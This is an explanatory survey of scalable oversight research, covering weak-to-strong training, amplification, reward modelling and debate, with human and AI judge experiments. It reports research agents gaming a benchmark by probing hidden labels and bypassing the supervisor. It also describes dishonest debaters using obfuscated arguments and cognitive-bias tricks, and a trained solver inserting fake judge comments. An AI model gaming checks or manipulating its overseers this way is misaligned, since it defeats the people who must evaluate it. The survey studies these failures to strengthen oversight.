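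They also found evidence that the student already has the concept. They used true labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the internal activity of large models, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of the language tasks. After they trained the models on weak labels, the same kind of classifier averaged 78%, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the models' internal activity.

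Theorists have proposed several reasons why the student doesn't copy everything from the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at how much the two models' knowledge differs, which could explain how a student that is 60% accurate might reach 75% with a teacher that is 70% accurate. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves for a simplified two-layer network that the student can find the right feature within knowledge it already has, but that the teacher's error limits how precisely it can do so.

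The student's accuracy depends on when training stops. In reward modelling with a much weaker supervisor, it often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same pattern in small image-recognition networks. Given plenty of data, the student at first corrected its teacher's labels and made almost no errors, but training it until it fitted every label removed this advantage. Burns and colleagues could find the best stopping point only by checking against true labels. Stopping there raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language questions.

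### Unfamiliar data

In those experiments the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on, but people often have to judge unfamiliar cases, as a radiologist does with scans from a new type of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

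Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models. The student first trains only on examples that all of them label the same way. Training then alternates between fitting the student to a weighted average of the weak models' labels and adjusting the weights to favor models whose labels agree with what the student has learned so far. In most runs, the most accurate weak model received the most weight, even though the procedure had no true labels.

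On wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images that differed from the supervisors' training data, RAVEN with three weak models raised the average PGR from 1.8% to 16.1%. The students still averaged only 51.5% accuracy, against a ceiling of 81.2%. On product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, PGR for one pair of language models rose from 30% to 86%. The supervisor and the ceiling were only 4.4 points apart, so accuracy improved by about 2.5 points.

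In most of these tests the weak models differed only in their random starting values, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how much human experts vary. RAVEN also starts by training the student on the labels that the supervisors agree on. If the supervisors are doctors who all learned the same mistake at the same medical school, the student will learn that mistake first.

### Deciding which labels to use

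Another approach is to ignore the supervisor when the student knows better. Lang and colleagues trained the student to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question, using other question sets with known answers. Above 80%, it trained on its own answer. Below that, it used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. PGR rose in every comparison with plain training on weak labels:

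| Questions | PGR with GPT-2 as supervisor, plain and selective | PGR with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, plain and selective |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 46% → 65% | 45% → 71% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | 4% → 15% | 18% → 41% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 21% → 35% | 21% → 45% |

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of its labels was right. They applied the network to new question sets and kept only the labels it rated highest. In one test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 43.1%, and the student scored 73.8% before training on these labels. Training on unfiltered labels brought the student to 74.7%, on filtered labels to 80.9%, and on true labels to 81.2%.

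Those scores depend heavily on the baseline. Burns and colleagues' formula uses the teacher as the baseline, which would have given the student a PGR of 81% before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student instead, so unfiltered labels recover 12% of the gap and filtered labels recover 96%. Their measure is more informative here because it counts only what the labels added. The filter became less reliable when they moved it to a different format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

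*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that choosing the most accurate supervisor can be a mistake. For example, a student might only be able to fit a straight line relating a house's price to its floor area. One valuer overprices every extra square metre. Another makes errors of the same average size, but they depend on whether the house number is odd. The student learns the first valuer's error in full, while the second's mostly averages out, so the second is the better teacher. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

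Collecting more unlabelled data does not always let a developer tell these situations apart. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabelled observations. In one, a student that learns from the first supervisor outperforms that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. A modest number of correct labels can settle which supervisors to trust, and the number needed does not grow with the size of the student's representation. Their proofs cover only linear learners, which excludes the usual fine-tuning of a language model. Still, the selective method and the trust filter, which are practical methods, also rely on correct labels, taken from a related task.

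### AI agents working on the method

In 2026 AI agents started to do this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a pair of small open models and a set of chat answers with known preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work over five days, which cost about $18,000.

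One of the agents' methods treats each weak label as uncertain evidence. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on similar examples, combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then repeats the process with the improved student. This method reached 78%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it recovered 94% of the performance gap, and on coding, where it recovered 47%. The agents' second-best method made the coding results worse. When the researchers adapted the method based on uncertain labels to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's preferences was too crude.

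The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent bypassed the supervisor by choosing the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Others worked out the true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the reported PGR went up. People had to find and disqualify these entries. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of times, so the later tests on mathematics and coding are better evidence than the 97% result.

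### Whether people resemble the small model

A small model supervising a larger one and a human supervising a superhuman system are both less capable than their students, but they might make very different mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied less of a small model's error, perhaps because another model's mistakes are hard to imitate. Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate, because language models learn from so much human writing and are good at predicting what people will say.

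To test what happens when a student can easily imitate its supervisor, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. People judging AI outputs do make consistent mistakes. For example, hurried readers accepted 65% of a trained model's wrong answers. If a student can predict those mistakes, this experiment is a better guide to human supervision than the encouraging results on language questions.

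The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because internet text contains the answers to many of the questions, or to similar ones. No such text would exist for knowledge that no person has. A smaller experiment with images partly addresses this concern. The students had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen the categories. One of them still reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with its supervisor's 56.6% and a ceiling of 74.9%.

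With a superhuman system, nobody would have true labels for the hardest questions, so developers could not calculate PGR on them, choose the best moment to stop training, or notice if the confidence loss backfired, as it did on BoolQ. Burns and colleagues also assume that the model they start from has no long-term goals and is not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive model might give the answers its supervisor expected and withhold better ones.

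Unlike these small models, people can label only the cases they are sure about and hope that the student generalises to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using only correct answers as labels. Models trained only on easy puzzles did well on the full range, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models with no such training, and sometimes slightly worse. This result is discouraging for safety research, where Bowkis and colleagues count generalisation among the leading candidates for training AI agents on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

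A weak supervisor may be more useful as a critic than as a source of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a weak model suggest how to revise an answer. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem or decide which answer is right. Its suggestion only has to avoid misleading the strong model, which can then make better use of what it knows. They found that these critiques improved strong models on reasoning tasks if they were good enough. Similarly, a person who cannot tell whether a long argument is correct may still be able to point to a step that needs rechecking.

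## Breaking a judgement into parts a person can check

Suppose an AI system writes a 600-page report advising a town council to build a flood barrier. The councillors could check a sum or compare a quotation with its source, but none of them could judge the whole report. Three proposals from 2018 are based on the hope that people who cannot judge a large question can still judge small ones, if AI systems help to divide it up.

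### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or mark. Each round has four steps:

1. A person takes a question, such as whether the town should build the barrier, and splits it into smaller ones, such as what it would cost and how often the river floods.
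2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give that combined answer directly.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions with help from several copies of the model, and the model learns to imitate those answers too. Nobody has to read all 600 pages of the report, because a question about it can be split into questions about chapters, then pages, then single facts. The person's values affect the final answer through how they combine the smaller ones, for example in how much weight they give to cost.

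Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. The question of where an item is after 40 shuffles can be split into where it is after 20 and where another 20 shuffles move it from there. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of them. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can split real ones.

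The method works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small and inefficient, since even a 10% gain gives the model something to learn. But mistakes can build up. If an answer depends on ten parts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the answer has about a 90% chance of being right. If each part depends on ten more, all 100 have to be right, and the chance falls to about 37%.

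### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using AI systems to help people rate finished work. The council would first train simple assistants whose work councillors can rate themselves, perhaps one to check arithmetic and another to summarise the rainfall data. With the assistants' help, councillors would then rate whole reports, and their ratings would train the report-writing system through a reward model, as in RLHF. That system could then help people rate something harder, such as a flood plan for the entire region.

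Amplification trains a model to reproduce an answer that a person and some copies of the model have put together. Recursive reward modelling only needs them to recognise a good answer, so the trained system could produce a better answer than they could. This advantage depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

Dividing an evaluation into parts also leaves room for reward hacking. Leike and colleagues warn that the division must be exhaustive, because training may push any omitted aspect in an undesirable direction. For example, if no assistant checks what happens downstream, the system could earn a high score for a barrier that floods the next village. They suggest having one AI system propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the early assistants' mistakes would grow in later rounds or whether training could correct them.

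### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems compete to convince a person:

1. Both systems receive the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense.

Suppose one system defends the flood report and the other criticises it. The critic objects that chapter 9 overstates how often the river floods. The defender cites 60 years of readings from a river gauge. The critic replies that engineers moved the gauge in 1987 to a narrower stretch, where the same flow gives a higher reading, and that chapter 9 does not correct for this. The councillors now only have to check whether the gauge moved and whether the chapter corrects for the move.

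The judge of a debate sees only one line of argument out of thousands. That line is still evidence about the rest, because a strong critic would choose its best objection, and if that fails, weaker ones probably would too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players and learn something about who played better.

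Debate works only if honest debaters have the advantage. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the dishonest side avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited it. Barnes and Christiano addressed the ambiguity with a rule that would be easy to apply to AI systems. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy cannot adjust its answer to suit the debate because it has not seen what happened after the statement.

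### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also analysed debate with the person replaced by a polynomial-time judge, a program whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, since a computer can try every possible certificate one after another and reuse the same memory.

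PSPACE also includes questions about exact counts, such as how many solutions a formula has. The earlier formula, "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", has four. Suppose a defender claims that it has five:

1. The judge asks how many solutions have A true and how many have A false. The defender's numbers must add up to five, so it answers three and two. The correct numbers are two and two, so the critic challenges the three.
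2. The defender has to divide those three by whether B is true, and answers two and one. The critic challenges the two.
3. The defender divides those two by whether C is true, and answers one and one. The critic challenges the one with C false.
4. The judge tries A true, B true and C false. The second bracket fails, so this is not a solution and the defender loses.

A defender that gives the correct total never has to give a wrong number, so the critic has nothing to challenge. For a formula with 300 letters, the debate takes 300 challenges, and the judge checks 300 additions and one combination of values. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers.

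### Checking a million steps by reading 23 bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes in two bits and puts out one. The defender writes down the output of every gate. The critic then gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks that single gate. So the judge never has to read more than this many bits:

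log₂(size) + 3

where "size" is the number of gates. A circuit with 2²⁰ gates has 1,048,576 of them. Writing down the number of any one gate takes 20 bits, and the gate's output and inputs take three more, so the judge reads 23 bits. A circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, would take 33.

No protocol can reduce the number of bits the judge reads by much, because if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to read at least log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number need only grow in proportion to log n. Only the judge does less work, since the defender still has to write out a million values.

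These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic finds an error whenever there is one. They also assume that the problem breaks down into small steps and that the judge decides each step correctly. Anyone can check a logic gate against a table of four rows. Irving and colleagues argue that people could sometimes judge steps nearly as reliably in an unfamiliar subject. Someone who had never studied a branch of mathematics might still see that a conclusion follows from three agreed statements, without knowing all the terms. But a flood report also contains value judgements, such as "losing the riverside view is acceptable", which can't be checked against a table.

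### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest one can exploit this by making what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can say where the fatal flaw is.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of the two statements is false, but an opponent that could always tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. If the opponent guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides it again in the same way. The debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factors, so the judge sees a true statement.

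Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They were more worried that people could construct similar arguments about ordinary physics questions, such as one about icebergs. To make such an argument, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims are probably false, but the debater does not know which.

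The judge could not reject an argument just because it was long and a few errors could ruin it, since this was also true of the honest arguments. Checking steps at random does not help much either. If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw, checking 50 steps finds it only 5% of the time. The critic can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

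Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or remains sound despite a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An engineer with 30 years' experience may have good reason to be 90% confident that a barrier will hold, but be unable to set out the reasons in steps a councillor could check. Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge applies here, and it applies to learned solutions too.

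### Making the arguer find the error

The most developed reply is prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one system, the prover, make a claim and split it into parts. The other system, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one part to pursue and states whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error. The process repeats on smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge one.

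In the earlier protocol, the critic had to find the flaw, but here the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, so it no longer gains by hiding a flaw from both sides. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to choose a part and will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The estimator can still treat the whole claim as false, because its probabilities allow for exactly one false part.

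An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every smaller question its argument depends on and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all 50 of its parts to be true, ρ is 50, and a 1% chance of each part being wrong could produce a 50% chance of the conclusion being wrong. If it needs support from only a majority of studies, and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, and the same 1% chance for each study produces at most a 4% chance of the conclusion being wrong.

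If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The protocol is therefore cautious and will reject some true conclusions because nobody has found a stable argument for them. The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the original version. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

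The theorem's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, so it does not cover every one. The estimator's best strategy may also depend on the prover's, and the computing it needs grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. In the proof, the amount of computing includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is about a billion when q is ten.

### Sampling the evidence

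*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes some of those limits. The first debater splits a claim into parts and states which are true. The second can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the first loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise the second debater picks a part at random, using weights calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

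For example, suppose a statistical method is acceptable if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. The first debater claims that 66 do. If the method is not acceptable, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. The second debater can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim, without knowing which papers are bad. If the first debater had claimed only 50, a single bad paper could have changed the result. The second debater would have had to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol rejects such an argument as too sensitive.

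When each part needs its own argument, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times would catch a false conclusion at least 95% of the time, and a person would judge one small claim at the end of each debate. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 small claims.

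This guarantee holds for each individual question, and the honest strategy is the same whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that learns about people's judgement only by asking them questions cannot use many fewer than ρᵈ human judgements. They call their protocol "instance-optimal" because this limit applies to each problem, not only the hardest ones.

A long mathematical proof would fail the stability test, because one false step can invalidate it. That matters less where a proof assistant can check every step. The flood report contains both stable and unstable arguments. The claim that the river floods often might rest on dozens of gauges, old photographs and parish records, and it could still hold if several of them were wrong. The conclusion that the barrier will stand depends on a series of calculations, and one wrong figure for the strength of the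 soil could invalidate it. The council would need engineers to check every step of those calculations, even if the rest of the report did well in a debate.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

In all these protocols, a person eventually has to judge a small claim correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as showing that a dishonest debater could win if judges make systematic errors. For example, a "hundred-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Suppose many councillors think it comes once a century, so that a town flooded last year is safe for decades. A dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards this mistake, and because training rewards winning, later debates would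 end there more and more often. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this and suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and finding out which questions people judge badly. If three judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three misunderstand the term "hundred-year flood", voting will not correct the mistake. Voudouris and colleagues recommend varied juries for this reason, but warn that biases everyone shares would remain. Carro and colleagues found the same problem in panels of copies of one AI model, although debate improved the accuracy of the human judges in their study.

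Limiting how much debaters can say may also help. Kenton and colleagues think that systems trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge by default, at least with current models and protocols. In their experiments, limits of up to 150 words per debater prevented this, but they acknowledge that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic of the flood report could explain in 150 words that the gauge had moved, but might need several pages to explain why the report's statistical model of rare floods does not suit a steep valley.

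## Experiments on whether assisted judges reach the truth

The theorems about debate assume that the judge decides each small claim correctly. Only experiments can show how well real judges perform. Scoring those judges requires someone who knows the right answers, but oversight matters most on questions where nobody knows them.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested sandwiching as a way round this problem. Researchers pick a task on which an AI system is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the system to get answers they can trust, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts mark the results at the end.

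Bowman and colleagues give the example of a group of people with no medical training who must get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated and debunked work. The group might ask the same question in several ways and accept only consistent answers. Doctors would then check the advice, and the group would improve its method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert could reliably check the results if the system were better than every expert.

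Bowman and colleagues also ran a simple version, in which people could only chat with an unreliable AI assistant. One group answered exam questions from many specialised subjects. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read a story properly. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

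The experiments used answer keys instead of experts. The model's ability was meant to fall between the participants' and the experts', so the researchers excluded one person from each of the two five-member groups for doing too well unaided (84% against 57% for the others on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). The results therefore come from only eight people. The assistant also had no incentive to argue for a wrong answer. Debate is a harder test because one side often has to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can.

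### Early debate experiments

Most early experiments created a gap in knowledge by hiding a story from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters have read the story and can show the judge certified quotations from it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Kenton and colleagues recount mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people did the debating, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters and a hidden text, while an earlier study led by Kenton, which also tried tasks with nothing hidden, found much less consistent benefits. *Training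 Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear improvement in judges' accuracy from training the debaters.

### People reading debates

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported a test with 507 people and no hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. Each person chose a statement and gave a confidence score, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, people questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one of the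 two statements.

| How people reached a verdict | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

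These figures are encouraging, but the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. The people who read a debate started well below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Their final score was about nine points above that of the consultancy group, but with around 100 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

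The voting results are stronger, but Carro and colleagues calculated them from individual answers rather than having groups vote. Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve groups' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Judgements made with high confidence after a debate were more often right. Across the people who read debates alone or in groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judgements made up little more than a quarter of the total. An organisation could accept them and send the rest to somebody better qualified. That would work only while confidence goes with accuracy, and the consultancy result suggests that one persuasive system can make judges more confident without making them more accurate.

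### Tricks of presentation

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one side exploits its readers' weaknesses, which nobody had told the debaters in that earlier study to do. They had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks: anchoring the reader on early information, padding, fallacious reasoning, or professional-sounding jargon. The side accusing the culprit used these tricks as often as the other side did, and the evidence in the story stayed the same.

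On average, the tricks raised the win rate of the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each was based on too few people to be statistically significant alone. Padding had the largest estimate, but the padded arguments also contained one extra supporting reason, so some of that effect may have been a sensible response to the added reason.

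The researchers had screened the debates beforehand, keeping a manipulated version only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of casual rhetoric. But training a debater on a judge's verdicts also selects for whatever sways the judge, over far more attempts.

The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a trick were less likely to choose that side, doing so 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose written explanations concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Careful readers may do better at everything, so these results do not show that telling people to look for tricks or physical evidence would help.

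People in the study were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the actual culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one, so the gap could be partly because the two stories in which that side spoke first were easier.

The two studies are compatible. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the true side did 7.6 points better than a coin toss, and in Liu and colleagues' debates, a trick gave an advantage of 8.6 points. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a dishonest debater that used such tricks against an honest one that did not could cancel most or all of the true side's small advantage.

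### AI models as judges

Developers who want to train a model on debates need millions of verdicts, so they are likely to use AI judges. Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges, with no information hidden from them. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. The changes for the other four large commercial models could have been due to chance, including Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85.3% to 79.0%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

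The large models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate could add little. To make room for improvement, the researchers also instructed models to start from a particular belief, which was false in half the runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to abandon that viewpoint if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

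Discussion among copies of one model could make their judgments less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an account of when debate helps AI judges. One model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The researchers compare this with a version without the critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

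| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by endorsing fewer wrong answers.

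In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. If a critic objects that a program fails when the input is zero, for example, a good judge traces the program with that input, while a poor one just notes that the critic raised a concern. The gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it checked the answer less often and didn't check the critic's claims instead.

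A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge in each successful pairing gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In a later paper that adds a mathematics task, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they say a judge must reach a threshold of capability to benefit. That fits the programming results, where the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems itself and the other two could solve 59% and 52%. But the two judges that benefited on logic puzzles could solve only 13% and 29%, so no single score marks the threshold for every task. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the judge's ability, its habit of checking or the critic's advantage matters most.

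### Training the debaters

None of these 2026 studies trained the debaters further. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and a judge that can assess ordinary arguments may fail to assess arguments that training has selected for persuading it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this problem already occurs when a model trains on its own verdicts, because its answers become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

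In a mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this. One Gemini model was both solver and critic, and a weaker Gemini model was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with training on the true answers. The performance gap recovered by debate was therefore (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%. This estimate is sensitive to the 77.3% figure, which comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been about 37%.

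Without a critic, both accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell. With a critic, both held up for much longer. That matters more than a slightly higher peak to a developer who cannot tell when to stop.

Without a critic, the solver learned the crude trick of inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These habits did not develop when the solver faced a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

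The critic behaved less well. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. Without a limit on the length of its responses, it won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so a dishonest critic does no harm as long as the solver's best strategy is still to answer correctly.

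A solver could still learn from a judge that a critic has fooled, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose harsh criticism leads the judge to accept only 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones. The solver is still over three times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution as for a wrong one. Wells and colleagues found something similar in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss. The solver became more accurate during training even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's starting model could already solve most of its easier problems, and suspect that this is why Wells's team restricted how long the model could reason. Kenton's own model had more to learn, both as a solver and as a critic.

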